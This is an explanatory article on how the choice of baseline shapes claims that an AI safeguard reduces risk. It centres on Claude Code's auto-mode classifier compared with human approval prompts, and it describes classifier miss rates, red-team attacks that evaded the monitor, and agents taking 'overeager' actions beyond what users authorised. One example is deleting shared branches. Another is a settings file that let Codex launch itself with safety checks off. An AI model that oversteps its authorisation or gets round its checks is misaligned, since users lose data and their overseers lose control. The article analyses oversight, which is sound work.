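# Choosing the baseline when claiming that an AI safeguard reduces risk

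## What a baseline is and how it changes a claim of reduced risk

A baseline is the situation without the safeguard, which people use as a comparison to measure the safeguard's effect. Every claim that a safeguard reduces risk depends on a baseline, even if nobody states it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, faced this issue in 2026 with a new automatic check for Claude Code, a program that writes software and runs commands on its user's computer. The check blocks dangerous commands, but it missed 17% of them in one of Anthropic's tests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that whether this is acceptable "depends on what you're comparing against". It calls the new check a substantial improvement for people who had switched off all checks, but arguably a regression for people who read every command carefully before approving it.

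The safeguard is the same in both verdicts. Testing it alone gives only half of the comparison, and someone has to choose the other half, the baseline. Often the choice is made by the organisation making the claim, which wants a favourable result. Medical researchers, who call the baseline the comparator, have worked on this problem for decades. It also arises in AI screening software, the approval of medical devices and the risk policies of companies that build the most capable AI models.

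### The world nobody observes

A baseline is a counterfactual, meaning an account of what would have happened if one thing had been different. Suppose a coding agent tries to delete a customer database and the safeguard blocks the command. If the user would have stopped the command herself, the safeguard prevented no harm. But she never got the chance, so nobody will find out whether she would have stopped it.

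In *Statistics and Causal Inference*, Holland (1986) gives each unit u, here one attempted command, two potential outcomes: Y_t(u) if it receives the treatment and Y_c(u) if it receives the control. The effect of the treatment on that unit is the difference, Y_t(u) − Y_c(u). Only one of the two outcomes ever happens, so the difference cannot be observed. Holland calls this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. He also stresses that "the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause", so a safeguard's effect is defined only relative to a named alternative.

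Holland described two ways around the problem. One is to assume that things stay the same. For example, a person who flicks a switch and sees the lamp come on assumes that the room would otherwise have stayed dark. The other is to estimate an average effect instead of the effect in a single case, by exposing some units to the treatment and others to the control and comparing the averages. Both need assumptions that nobody can fully test.

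Software safeguards are easier to compare with a baseline than drugs are in one respect. A tester can show the same recorded command to an automatic check and to a human reviewer and score both, whereas a patient cannot take the drug and the placebo at the same time. It is harder to recreate the reviewer's state of mind during routine work, after, say, forty approvals.

For rare or catastrophic harms, there may be no experiment, so analysts have to estimate the baseline. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) defines baseline risk as the risk without any use of large language models, and estimates it from historical frequencies, case studies and expert opinion. Such estimates vary a lot in quality. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) contrasts cyberattacks, where breach reports and counts of known vulnerabilities can correct a wrong guess, with biological threats,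 where expert judgement is a central source.

### A simple model of harm

Four quantities are enough to show how the choice of baseline works. Let N be the number of actions an AI system attempts, d the share of them that are dangerous, c the catch rate (the share of dangerous actions that a reviewer or safeguard blocks) and v the severity, the average harm done by a dangerous action that gets through. The miss rate is 1 − c. Expected harm is then

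H = N × d × (1 − c) × v

If a system attempts 10,000 actions and 1% are dangerous, it attempts 100 dangerous actions. If the check catches 80 of them, 20 get through, and at $1,000 of damage each, the expected harm is $20,000. Such formulas are standard in risk analysis. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* multiplies the number of attempts by the probability of success and the harm. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), which reviews 210 benchmarks, recommends that benchmark designers treat risk as severity times likelihood.

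Now write c_s for the catch rate of the safeguard and c_b for that of the baseline. If N, d and v are the same in both worlds, subtracting one harm from the other gives the absolute reduction:

H_b − H_s = N × d × v × (c_s − c_b)

Dividing by the harm under the baseline gives the relative reduction:

(H_b − H_s) / H_b = 1 − (1 − c_s) / (1 − c_b)

N, d and v cancel out of the relative figure, so it can be calculated without knowing how common or how harmful dangerous actions are. This also makes it easy to oversell, because a 78% reduction could mean thousands of prevented accidents a year or less than one. *Estimating the Relative Vaccine Efficacy of mRNA-1010 to High-Dose Influenza Vaccine* (Nguyen, Settembre and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula for a flu vaccine. In a large trial, Moderna's new vaccine cut influenza in people aged 65 and over by 27.4% relative to a standard-dose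 vaccine. No trial has compared it with the stronger high-dose vaccine, so the researchers, most of them Moderna employees, modelled that comparison and estimated a 12.4% reduction. In absolute terms, this is about 6 fewer cases for every 1,000 people vaccinated. The three figures are consistent with each other, though some sound much more impressive than others.

The model leaves out the false-positive rate, the share of harmless actions that a safeguard wrongly blocks. A check that blocked everything would have a perfect catch rate, but nobody would use it. The model also treats severity as an average, which can hide a safeguard's failure to catch the most harmful actions. Suppose that 90 of 100 dangerous actions cost $1 each and the other 10 cost $100 each. A safeguard that catches 80 of the $1 actions and none of the $100 actions has a catch rate of 80%, but it cuts the harm only from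 $1,090 to $1,010, or by about 7%.

### One safeguard against four baselines

A hypothetical safeguard that catches 80 of 100 equally severe dangerous actions could be compared with four baselines. The first is no control. The second is a reviewer who clicks through requests by habit and catches 10, which represents what people really do. The third is an attentive expert who catches 90, and the fourth is an ideal reviewer who is always right.

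| Baseline | Misses under the baseline | Misses with the safeguard | Absolute reduction | Relative reduction | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 100 | 20 | 80 | 80% | Does it do anything? |
| Actual practice (catches 10) | 90 | 20 | 70 | 78% | Should we switch? |
| Expert (catches 90) | 10 | 20 | −10 | −100%: harm doubles | Could a person do better? |
| Ideal (catches 100) | 0 | 20 | −20 | Undefined | How much risk is left? |

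The no-control baseline is the easiest to beat, because blocking a single dangerous action is enough. It is the right comparison for testing whether a safeguard works, and for people who would otherwise run the AI without one.

Comparison with actual practice matters to a team deciding whether to replace what it has now, but a safeguard can do well in that comparison and still perform poorly overall. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001) warns drug companies that two treatments will look similar in a trial if neither of them works. Similarly, a safeguard that caught 10 of 100 dangerous actions would match the careless reviewer exactly, and 90 would go through either way.

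An expert is a sensible baseline where one is actually available, but the comparison also depends on whether the safeguard replaces her or works alongside her. Replacing her raises the misses from 10 in 100 to 20 in 100. If she stays, and her mistakes are independent of the safeguard's, the two together miss 0.1 × 0.2, or 2 in 100. Their mistakes will usually overlap somewhat, because a subtle command is hard for either to catch, and she may be less careful once she knows a machine is also checking. Still, the fact that a safeguard is worse than an expert is a reason not to replace her with it, and is little evidence against using both.

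The relative formula is undefined when the baseline is the ideal reviewer, because the baseline harm is zero. The residual risk, which is the harm to expect with the safeguard in place, can still be stated. Here it is 20 misses, the only figure that is the same in every row of the table.

The relative reduction differs little between weak baselines. It is 80% against a baseline that catches none of 100 dangerous actions and 78% against one that catches 10. But it falls faster and faster as the baseline's catch rate approaches the safeguard's. It is 60% against a reviewer who catches 50, 33% against one who catches 70, and zero against one who catches 80. So for this safeguard, whether ordinary users catch 10% or 70% of dangerous actions matters far more than whether they catch 0% or 10%.

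*Interpretation of active-control randomised trials* (Dunn, Stirrup and colleagues, 2023) gives nearly the same example with vaccines. In a hypothetical trial, one group gets a new COVID-19 vaccine and an equally large group gets the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine, which prevents about 95% of cases. There are 80 cases in the new vaccine's group and 20 in the Pfizer–BioNTech group. If the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine prevents 95% of cases, those 20 are the remaining 5%, so each group would have had 400 cases without any vaccine. The new vaccine therefore prevented 320 of 400 cases, an efficacy of 80%, even though having four times as many cases looks like a good reason to reject it. The real Oxford–AstraZeneca vaccine had roughly the same efficacy, and it was cheaper and easier to store than the Pfizer–BioNTech one.

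The weak point in this calculation is the figure of 400. Nobody in the trial went unvaccinated, so the figure depends entirely on assuming that the 95% efficacy from an earlier trial still holds. If the established vaccine had been only 85% effective against the strains then circulating, the same 20 cases would imply 133 cases without vaccination, and the new vaccine's efficacy would drop to 40%. Dunn and colleagues accept that the number of cases without vaccination is hard to estimate, and they recommend showing how the result changes over a range of plausible values. The same advice applies to anyone who compares a safeguard with a human reviewer and then wants to say how it compares with no control.

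### Thresholds and answer keys

People easily confuse a baseline with an acceptability threshold, the level of risk or performance that someone has decided is good enough. In the vaccine example, the World Health Organization and the FDA had set a threshold of 50% efficacy for licensing. The new vaccine would fail at 40%, but at 80% it passes even though it is much less effective than its comparator.

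The invented safeguard can also beat a baseline but fail a threshold, or the reverse. If a company will tolerate at most 5 misses in 100, the safeguard fails, although it removes 78% of the harm that occurs under current practice. If the company will tolerate 25, the safeguard passes, even if an expert would have let through half as much harm. A threshold may need a baseline too (50% efficacy means 50% fewer cases than with no vaccine), but choosing the baseline and choosing how much harm to accept are separate decisions, and someone should be able to justify each.

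An answer key records which test actions were actually dangerous, and testers use it to score both the safeguard and the baseline. The ideal reviewer in the table is one who always agrees with the key, so that baseline is only as good as the people who wrote the key. If the experts who wrote it also serve as the expert baseline, they will score 100% regardless of their skill, because they are being scored against their own answers.

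Sometimes a baseline is available but the correct answers are unknown. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) uses the example of evaluating tenders, the bids that companies submit for a contract. The old procedure uses two human evaluators, and the new one pairs a human with an AI system. Nobody knows the correct score for a bid, so the comparison uses measures such as how consistently each pair decides. Over 200 synthetic cases, the rate of inconsistent decisions was 0.2% lower for the human–AI pair. This is decent evidence that the new procedure is at least as consistent as the old one, but it doesn't show how many decisions were wrong, because two evaluators who share a bias will reliably agree even when they are wrong.

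### Tasks, users and volume

"Compared with human review" is too vague to be a baseline because it doesn't specify who reviews, what they review or how much of it. The FDA's *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021) tells drug companies to specify the alternative treatment, the population of patients, the outcome and the way of summarising it before a trial begins. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) similarly asks researchers who study how AI affects people's performance to name the system, the outcome, the population and the counterfactual in the description of the study. A claim about a safeguard that met these standards might read "cuts the loss of data by 78% among professional programmers working on their own code, compared with the approvals they give today".

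The choice of tasks can determine the result of a comparison in advance. The FDA's guidance on control groups gives the example of a trial full of patients who have already failed to respond to the older drug, which favours the new one. Testing a safeguard only on commands that human reviewers had wrongly approved would favour the safeguard in the same way, because the reviewers' catch rate would be zero by definition. Testing it only on commands they had stopped would favour the reviewers just as unfairly.

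The baseline also depends on who the users are and how long they have been working. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study Anthropic ran with paid testers, who stopped about one in six dangerous commands early in a session and about one in twenty after 50 or more prompts. Both figures reflect actual practice, at least in a test environment where the code was not the testers' own. The difference between them is small when the safeguard being compared catches 80%. A team of security engineers who review five commands a day could be a very different baseline.

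The estimate of risk with the safeguard should also account for users switching it off. If they do so in a quarter of sessions and check nothing themselves, a safeguard that catches 80 of 100 when running catches 60 overall. The same problem arises in drug trials when patients stop taking their pills. Under the FDA's 2021 guidance, companies state in advance whether they are measuring the effect of prescribing the drug, whatever patients then do, or the effect it would have if everyone kept taking it. Both can be sensible to measure, but the results are not interchangeable.

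Volume is the easiest part to forget because N cancels out of the relative formula, but it cancels only if it is the same in the baseline as with the safeguard. A safeguard that removes interruptions encourages people to use the system more. Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted its automatic check produce about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code, though some of that gap may come from busier programmers adopting it first. If the invented safeguard did raise the number of actions by 25%, with the same share of them dangerous, it would let through 25 dangerous actions instead of 20. Compared with the careless reviewer, the relative reduction would fall only from 78% to 72%. Compared with a reviewer who misses 24 of 100 dangerous actions, total harm would rise slightly, even though the safeguard has the better catch rate.

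## Approval prompts in coding agents and how much users catch

The careless reviewer who catches 10 dangerous actions in 100 is hypothetical, but real users of coding agents do the same job. The agent shows a command it wants to run and waits for them to approve or reject it. Manual approval is close to the expert baseline if users read each command properly, and close to having no control if they rubber-stamp, approving by habit without examining the request. Finding out which is closer to the truth takes more than counting how often people click "approve".

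### When an agent asks

Coding agents differ in which actions they ask users to approve. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Claude Code by default asked before every file write and every shell command (an instruction to the computer's operating system). It could read and search files without asking. In August 2026 Anthropic stopped making these prompts the default for new sessions on individual and team subscriptions, though users can still choose them.

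Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, does most of its work in a sandbox, a restricted area where it can read files, edit a chosen folder and run local commands. It asks for approval only when it needs to act outside the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of OpenAI's internal use in which 720 of 10,000 actions would have produced a prompt.

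Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five commercial agents and found both extremes of asking for permission within ChatGPT. Its chat mode asked about every action that needed permission and offered no way to approve anything in advance. Its agent mode, which controls a remote browser, had no permission settings for the browser. So a catch rate measured with one kind of prompt may not hold for another.

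### What an approval rate can show

Users of Claude Code approved 93% of prompts according to Anthropic's account of March 2026, and 97% according to its account of August 2026. Anthropic takes the higher figure as a sign that many users click through reflexively, while granting that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. That second point matters a lot. Let d be the share of prompts that are dangerous, c the users' catch rate and f their false-positive rate. The share of prompts they reject is then

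R = d × c + (1 − d) × f

Suppose that R is 3%. If 3% of prompts are dangerous, a perfect reviewer would reject only those and approve the other 97%. Someone who rejected 3% of prompts at random would also approve 97%, but their catch rate would be only 3%.

Even if users rejected only dangerous commands, their catch rate could not exceed R / d, the rejection rate divided by the share of prompts that are dangerous. If 10% of prompts were dangerous, users who reject 3% would catch at most 30% of the dangerous commands. But this limit is useless when dangerous prompts are rarer than rejections, and they may well be. In the OpenAI sample, an AI reviewer denied 7 of the 720 requests, or about 1%. If the true share of dangerous requests in Claude Code were similar, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of prompts, more than real users do.

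The rise from 93% to 97% is just as hard to interpret. Users may have become more careless, or Claude may have proposed fewer commands worth rejecting.

Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, but only 3% of individual permission requests. This is decent evidence that the same people can push back when they are reading, but weaker evidence that they don't read permission requests. People reject plans for many reasons unrelated to danger, such as disliking the approach or wanting something smaller, and a request to run the project's tests gives them much less to disagree with.

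### An experiment with 1,053 testers

To measure a catch rate directly, researchers have to show people commands that the researchers already know are dangerous. Anthropic did this in its study of 1,053 paid testers, whom it hired through a research vendor to code in a test environment. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the text on the screen had changed.

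The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's classifier, the AI model behind its automatic check, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. The other cells of the table follow by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
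|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Replacing these testers with the classifier cuts misses from 910 to 116. That is an 87% reduction, slightly less than the 89% reduction compared with having no control.

The table also shows that the testers would have added little to the classifier. They caught 6 of the 116 commands it missed, or about 5%. If their mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16, so the commands that got past the classifier were probably harder for people too. Using both would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%, and the testers would have had to answer every prompt. An attentive expert might add much more.

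The classifier's catch rate stayed flat over a session, while the testers' fell from about 17% to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue or habit probably explains the drop, but Anthropic doesn't report whether it assigned the position of the dangerous command at random. If it didn't, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

### Reasons to doubt the 13.6%

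The testers had nothing to lose, since any database a command wiped would have been fake. Developers working on their own company's systems would probably catch more, so this comparison makes the classifier look better than it should.

The testers also knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful and would make the classifier look worse by comparison. The effect may be small, since nobody told them which behaviour was of interest. Some may even have assumed that the test environment was designed to be safe and approved actions more freely.

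Clearly dangerous commands should be easier to spot than subtle ones, so the testers and the classifier both probably caught more than they would have in harder cases. The effect on the gap between their catch rates is less clear. Most of the classifier misses that Anthropic examined in an earlier test came from misjudging whether the user had agreed to an action. Users know what they agreed to, but they have little chance to use that knowledge when a blatantly dangerous command is swapped in from outside. On ambiguous commands, an attentive user might do better compared with the classifier than these testers did, though someone who is barely reading would do worse.

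Anthropic gives no false-positive rate for the testers, which is a bigger gap in the evidence. Someone who rejected 13.6% of all prompts at random would catch as many dangerous commands as the testers did. Ordinary users reject about 3% of prompts, so a 13.6% catch rate suggests some ability to tell dangerous commands from harmless ones, but the 5% rate late in a session suggests hardly any. This comparison is rough because the testers and the ordinary users are different people. If the testers also blocked many harmless commands, their catch rate makes them look more discerning than they were. The same caveat applies to the classifier, because Anthropic measured its false positives on other traffic.

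Anthropic was assessing a product it was about to make the default, and it does not report who chose the dangerous commands. If its own staff did, their idea of a clearly dangerous command may match the categories they built the classifier to block, which would give the classifier an unfair advantage in the test. Having an outside vendor record the decisions guards against miscounting but not against this bias.

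These biases probably don't explain the whole gap, because people would have had to catch more than six times as many commands to match the classifier. The exact figure of 13.6% is much less certain than the finding that the classifier caught more than people did.

### Higher catch rates in other studies

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. The agent attempted 18 actions, of which 7 went beyond what the user had asked for. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to make 12 decisions each about an agent handling email, documents and procurement. Half of the requests broke a restriction the user had set. Both studies recorded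 how often people blocked good requests as well as bad ones.

| Study and prompt | Reviewers | Bad requests | Bad requests blocked | Good requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ordinary prompt | 1,053 paid testers | 1 per session | 14% | Not reported |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 | 45% | 8% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 34 non-developers | 7 of 18 | 60% | 6% |

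These people did far better than Anthropic's testers, probably in part because bad requests came up often enough to keep them suspicious. Anthropic's testers saw only one, in some cases after more than 50 ordinary prompts. Dangerous commands are presumably even rarer at work, so in this respect even 13.6% could overstate how often users catch them.

Catch rates also depend on the type of action. In Yan's study, 88% of participants who approved or rejected each action by hand let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked it to do but which would do little harm. Only 21% let it post publicly that the user was travelling. Without the phone call, their catch rate would have been 68%.

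Neither study ran Anthropic's classifier. If its 89% catch rate held for their tasks, which is a big assumption, it would cut misses by 80% compared with Hossain's volunteers and by 73% compared with Yan's participants, rather than the 87% in Anthropic's study. That would still be a large improvement, but the baseline would have far fewer misses than Anthropic's study implies.

Yan also tested whether people do better when they see fewer prompts. For 44 participants, an AI reviewer let 8 of the 18 actions through and passed the other 10 to the user, including all 7 that overstepped. These participants blocked 54% of the overstepping actions, no better than the 60% blocked by people who were asked about all 18.

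Another 35 participants wrote standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for categories such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the agent then asked, they still approved 67% of the overstepping actions, compared with 40% among people who had no rules and reviewed every action by hand. Perhaps writing the rules made them feel that they had already dealt with the risk. The two groups are not fully comparable, because Yan added people to the rules group after random assignment had ended, and these participants saw only the actions that their rules sent back to them.

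### What developers say they do

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) report the largest survey on this question in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, covering 203 developers in August and September 2026. They listed seven types of action, such as running destructive commands or reading files that contain secrets, and asked how often respondents approved each without close review. Sixty-four percent said they often did so for at least one type. Yet the most common safeguard, reported by 63%, was requiring approval or a warning before risky actions.

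Of the 105 developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. A difference that small could easily be chance. Checking finished code and checking a command before it runs seem to be separate habits, so a company that measured how well its engineers review code would learn little about how well they answer approval prompts.

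Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful either. Of those aware of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved without close review, compared with 43% of those aware of none. Wu and colleagues report this as an odds ratio of 3.02 (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 6.38). The odds are the number of people who do something divided by the number who don't, here 103/44 in the first group and 20/26 in the second. An odds ratio of about three corresponds here to a share of people only about 1.6 times as high.

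Heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more requests. This seems more likely than hearing about accidents making people careless. But when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, and for how they had joined the survey, the odds ratio fell only to 2.76. Other differences between the groups could still explain the association. A catch rate also cannot be calculated from the survey, because approving a familiar, low-risk command without studying it is often sensible.

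In other surveys, the share of users who said they read permission prompts carefully ranged from less than a fifth to about half. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked 107 software practitioners how they handle these prompts. About 48% said they read them carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default, with some people choosing more than one answer. A third said they had become less careful over time. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to get rid of them.

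People who believe they are careful may also be wrong. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people a coding agent whose work sometimes contained defects that the available checks did not reveal. Participants often missed these defects while feeling highly confident, but readily found faults when a check visibly failed. The study tested how people review code rather than how they answer approval prompts, but a dangerous command in an approval prompt usually comes without a failed check too.

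### Prompts that nobody answers

A catch rate for prompts applies only when a prompt appears, and many users have turned prompts off for some or all actions. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks off. By June 2026, about half of the active users of its command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Some of these rules allow any command. Many more allow anything that runs through an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can delete files or send data over the internet.

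Trębacz and colleagues found the same behaviour at OpenAI, where a sizable minority of users allowed every command beginning with "python". They also found a settings file that permanently allowed Codex to launch another instance of Codex with its safety checks off.

If a quarter of dangerous actions occur in sessions without prompts, and people catch 13.6% of the rest, they catch about 10% overall. This barely changes the classifier's relative reduction, which rises from 87% to 88%. Skipped prompts matter more when people catch more of the actions they are prompted about. If they catch 60% of those, the overall catch rate drops to 45%, and the relative reduction rises from 73% to 80%. Broad allow-rules would lower both overall catch rates further.

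According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, Anthropic's usage data show that new users let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions do so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic sees this as a change of strategy, in which people let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is a form of oversight, so a fair estimate of actual practice should include it. Stepping in afterward works if the user can undo a bad edit, but it is too late if the agent has deleted a database that has no backup.

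*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of agents harming users' files, of which 105 involved a failure of user review. In 80 of those 105, the user had set the agent to approve actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some reports belong to both groups). These reports can't show how often prompts work, because people don't report the harm they prevented by rejecting an action.

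### What better prompts achieve, and what they cost

Users miss problems partly because of how approval prompts are designed. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line, with little to help the user judge it. Even a short command may not show what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of a request to run a Python script called setup.py, which looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains.

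Hossain and colleagues tested how much more people catch when they see more. They gave each of four groups of 20 volunteers a different display:

| Display | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| Plus the exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Plus the user's restrictions and a full log of earlier steps | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
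| Same facts, organised around the action's consequences | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

The last display might show, for example, that the attachment about to go to an auditor contains raw invoice data, which the user had said not to send. Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Organising them around consequences seemed to help further, cutting bad approvals by about 8 percentage points after adjustment, but the 95% interval ran from a 20-point cut to a 4-point rise.

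The best display eliminated more than half of the misses seen under the ordinary prompt, so the catch rate of human review depends heavily on what the product's designers choose to show. A company that compares its new safeguard with people reading one-line commands is using a weaker baseline than it could have built.

However, better prompts also lead reviewers to stop more good requests and take longer to read. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 requests are bad and that reviewers behave as they did in the study. With the best display, they would stop about 31 more bad requests and about 580 more good ones than with the ordinary prompt. Someone who answers 100 prompts a day would spend 55 minutes reading them instead of 27, and probably no one would keep up the same attention when bad requests are this rare.

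One way to reduce the load on users is to let them give narrower permanent approvals. *Options, Not Clicks* tested a system in which "Always Allow" covers only actions within a specific boundary, instead of everything a tool can do. People chose "Always Allow" more often than they did with ordinary prompts, but each click permitted less, even when they clicked only to make the prompt disappear.

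## Replacing approval prompts with a classifier

The main part of auto mode, the Claude Code setting that replaces most approval prompts, is the classifier that blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers. Since launching auto mode in March 2026, Anthropic has compared it first with having no checks and later with ordinary users. Outside researchers have compared it with an answer key and other automatic checks. The results range from a very large improvement to almost none.

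### How auto mode decides

Claude Code puts each action that Claude proposes through a fixed order of checks. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the order is roughly this:

1. Claude Code looks for a rule the user has written. A narrow rule, such as one allowing a particular test command, usually settles the matter. Auto mode ignores very broad rules, such as one allowing every Python command, because they would let the riskiest commands skip the classifier.
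2. It allows actions that only read information, and edits to files in the project folder, apart from a few protected files.
3. It sends almost everything else to the classifier, including most shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project folder.
4. If the classifier blocks the action, Claude receives a reason and can look for a safer way to do the job. After 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

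The classifier does not check edits in the project folder, because doing so would slow down routine coding. Anthropic also argued in March that users can review these edits through version control software, which records earlier versions of a project.

The classifier is a language model that works in two stages. It first gives a quick yes or no, and is instructed to block when in doubt. Actions it allows run immediately. If it flags an action, it examines the same information again and reasons step by step before making the final decision. It checks the action against more than 20 kinds of forbidden behaviour, then a list of exceptions, and then what the user has asked for. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked Claude to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code) and Claude tried to delete branches on a shared server. Auto mode should block this, because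 the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

The classifier receives the user's messages and Claude's actions, but not the output of Claude's commands or Claude's explanations, so Claude can't use explanations to persuade it to approve an action. Leaving out the output keeps malicious instructions on a web page from reaching the classifier, but also removes useful information. For example, if Claude cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether Claude looked up the job's name or guessed it.

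Step 4 returns to manual prompts and so brings back the human reviewer, whose catch rate may be low. People might pay more attention to a prompt that appears only after several blocks, but Anthropic hasn't published a catch rate for these prompts. In Yan's experiment, people who saw fewer prompts did no better.

### The first results

In March, Anthropic tested auto mode on three sets of actions. The smallest set contained real "overeager" actions, in which Claude tried to help but went beyond what the user had authorised.

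| Test set | Cases | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real overeager actions | 52 | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic data leaks | 1,000 | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |
| Ordinary actions by Anthropic staff | 10,000 | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |

Adding the second stage made the classifier miss about 2.6 times as many overeager actions, but it cut wrongly blocked actions from about 850 in 10,000 to about 40. This may well be a good trade, because many users would probably switch off a check that stopped one harmless action in 12, leaving them with no protection.

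The 17% miss rate corresponds to 9 of the 52 actions. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval (Wilson's method) runs from about 9% to 30%. This uncertainty hardly matters if the baseline is no control, because auto mode would still prevent between about 70% and 91% of the harm. But it matters a lot if the baseline is a reviewer who catches 80%, because auto mode could cause anywhere from about half as much harm as that reviewer to about one and a half times as much.

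The 52 cases also can't be used to compare the classifier fairly with people. They came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or a later review had flagged it. Employees caught all the refused actions by definition, and the set leaves out any dangerous action that nobody noticed.

At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of at least one false block. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions include a block at Gusto, a company that adopted auto mode. It takes this as evidence that the classifier is useful, but false positives alone could produce a similar figure.

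### From "no checks" to "an average user"

At launch, Anthropic claimed only that auto mode was less risky than skipping all permissions, and it still advised using auto mode in isolated environments. In the technical account published that week, Anthropic similarly aimed to make autonomous work substantially safer than with no guardrails. In a later post on containing agents, Anthropic called human approval fallible because people pay less attention to each prompt as they see more of them. By August, Anthropic was asking whether auto mode was as safe as "an average user clicking through prompts", and it concluded that auto mode matched or beat manual review on every measure it tested.

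This change of baseline is reasonable because the decision had changed. In March, auto mode was an option for people who might otherwise switch off all checks. In August, it was about to become the default for people who still saw approval prompts, so it mattered how well those people answered them.

However, a new default also reaches users who are much more careful than average. It most affects people who never changed their settings. They may have kept the prompts because they are more careful than others, or they may never have thought about it. Anthropic still recommends manual review of high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the systems that serve real customers). Auto mode has since become the default for interactive sessions on every plan, except for organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, whose sessions still start with manual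 prompts.

Anthropic also used an earlier version of the classifier as a baseline. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of coding sessions and shared some of the successful ones so that Anthropic could strengthen the classifier. The miss rate across all the attacks then fell from 12% to 7%, a 42% reduction. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but it missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. This comparison is good evidence that the changes helped, but it doesn't measure whether either version is better than a person.

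### The August results against four baselines

In the tester study, the classifier missed 116 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 11 in 100. If all the commands are equally harmful, this one result leads to four different claims:

| Baseline | Misses per 100 under the baseline | Misses per 100 with auto mode | Harm with auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 100 | 11 | 89% less |
| The testers, who caught 13.6% | 86 | 11 | 87% less |
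| A hypothetical expert who catches 95% | 5 | 11 | About 2.2 times as much |
| An ideal reviewer | 0 | 11 | 11 misses remain |

The expert is hypothetical because nobody has measured how many of these commands a skilled, attentive reviewer would catch. To beat the classifier, a reviewer would need to catch more than 89%. The best group of volunteers in the study by Hossain and colleagues caught 76%, using a display that explained each action's consequences. If people could do equally well on Anthropic's commands, auto mode would still cut the harm by 54% compared with their review.

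The comparison with an expert also depends on the type of command. The testers saw clearly dangerous commands, but the 52 real actions were often more ambiguous. At the 17% miss rate for those actions, auto mode would do 3.4 times as much harm as the expert.

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, accepted that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. He also pointed out that it would still let through 11% of dangerous commands, and asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims.

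### Mixed baselines

Most companies don't match a single row of that table, because some of their users read prompts and others have switched them off. Let q be the share of dangerous actions that occur with checks off, and m the miss rate of the people who answer prompts. The overall miss rate is then

M = q + (1 − q) × m

If a quarter of dangerous actions go unchecked and people like the testers review the rest, M is about 90%, and moving everyone to auto mode would cut the harm by 88%. The unchecked share could be higher if people switch off checks for long, ambitious tasks.

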